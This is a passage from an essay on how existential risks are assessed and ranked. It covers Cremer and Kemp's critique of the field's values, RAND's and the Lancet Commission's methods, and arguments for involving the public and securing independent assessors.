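Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own values into the study of existential risk. They called its outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will transform humanity with a moral theory that adds up everyone's welfare and gives great weight to the distant future. On that view, a million years of contented human life without advanced technology would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp objected to letting so few people decide for everyone what counts as a disaster.

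They also criticised researchers in the field, who tended to study one hazard at a time and rely on experts' guesses, while neglecting the weaknesses that turn a hazard into a catastrophe.

RAND's assessment answers the first criticism better than the second. Willis and colleagues discuss utilitarianism, the moral theory behind much of the concern for future people, and set out the objections to it at some length. One is the political scientist Joseph Nye's fear of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Willis and colleagues then chose categories of harm that people with different moral views could all accept. Separate teams studied the six hazards, however, and concentrated on direct effects. The final chapter describes how hazards could combine, but doesn't assess any combination in detail. Willis and colleagues say they have low confidence in anyone's understanding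 of how a catastrophe would lead to collapse or extinction, which is the question that studying hazards separately does least to answer.

Both programmes also drew on a small circle of people. The Lancet Commission's figures for extinction by AI came from a tournament in which many of the experts had ties to effective altruism. Jason Matheny of RAND advised on RAND's report, which cites his paper on the high expected value of preventing extinction but also discusses his critics' arguments at length. These connections don't make the findings wrong, but when two assessments agree, it is worth checking whether they relied on the same people.

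An institution's assessments reflect its habits as well as its values. Murray's institute specialises in measuring the burden of disease, and the Commission he co-chaired measured nuclear war in DALYs. RAND developed a method for making decisions without agreed probabilities, and Robert Lempert, who helped apply it to climate policy, co-wrote the advice against centring the assessment on probabilities. Each group used the tools it knew best, so a government that wants to know how much its ranking depends on the tools could ask two very different institutions to assess the same list.

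One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that nobody needs unusual values to worry about extinction. It would kill everyone now alive, and that is reason enough to spend a good deal on preventing it. This is a better defence of studying extinction risks than of how they are ranked, since the ranking can still depend on how much future generations count.

Another reply is that letting more people take part wouldn't make the estimates more accurate. The survey of American graduates supports this, since their estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the question was asked. The public shouldn't vote on factual questions, such as how often supervolcanoes erupt. But specialists' training gives them no special authority on questions of value, such as how much risk an AI company may impose on everyone else or whether a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, so the public's view matters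 a great deal there.

An assessment mixes facts and values, so experts can't settle the facts separately and leave the values to everyone else. Even a seemingly technical choice, such as counting harm only until 2100, involves a value judgement and helps to put obesity ahead of extinction. Most of these judgements are made before there is a ranking to look at. Members of the public would therefore have to be involved before the experts begin, when somebody chooses the time horizon, the kinds of harm and the threshold for the list.

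Cremer and Kemp favour deliberation among ordinary citizens, a more varied group of researchers and more support for critics of the field. Boyd and Wilson (2023) want governments to include these risks in their national risk assessments, which officials often prepare in private, and to use longer time horizons and consult more widely. Willis and colleagues recommend that communities take part in decisions about managing the risks. The American Act requires sixteen sets of senior officials to take part in the assessment and the Secretary to consult experts on each type of threat, but it doesn't require anyone to consult the public.

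Wider participation takes time, and some details of biological or nuclear risks are too dangerous to share with a large group. Including more people also wouldn't make an assessment independent. A panel of citizens who hear only from an AI company's own staff will probably share that company's blind spots, and a research centre that depends on one government department may hesitate to embarrass it. Independent assessors need funding that the assessed organisation doesn't control and the freedom to publish unwelcome results.
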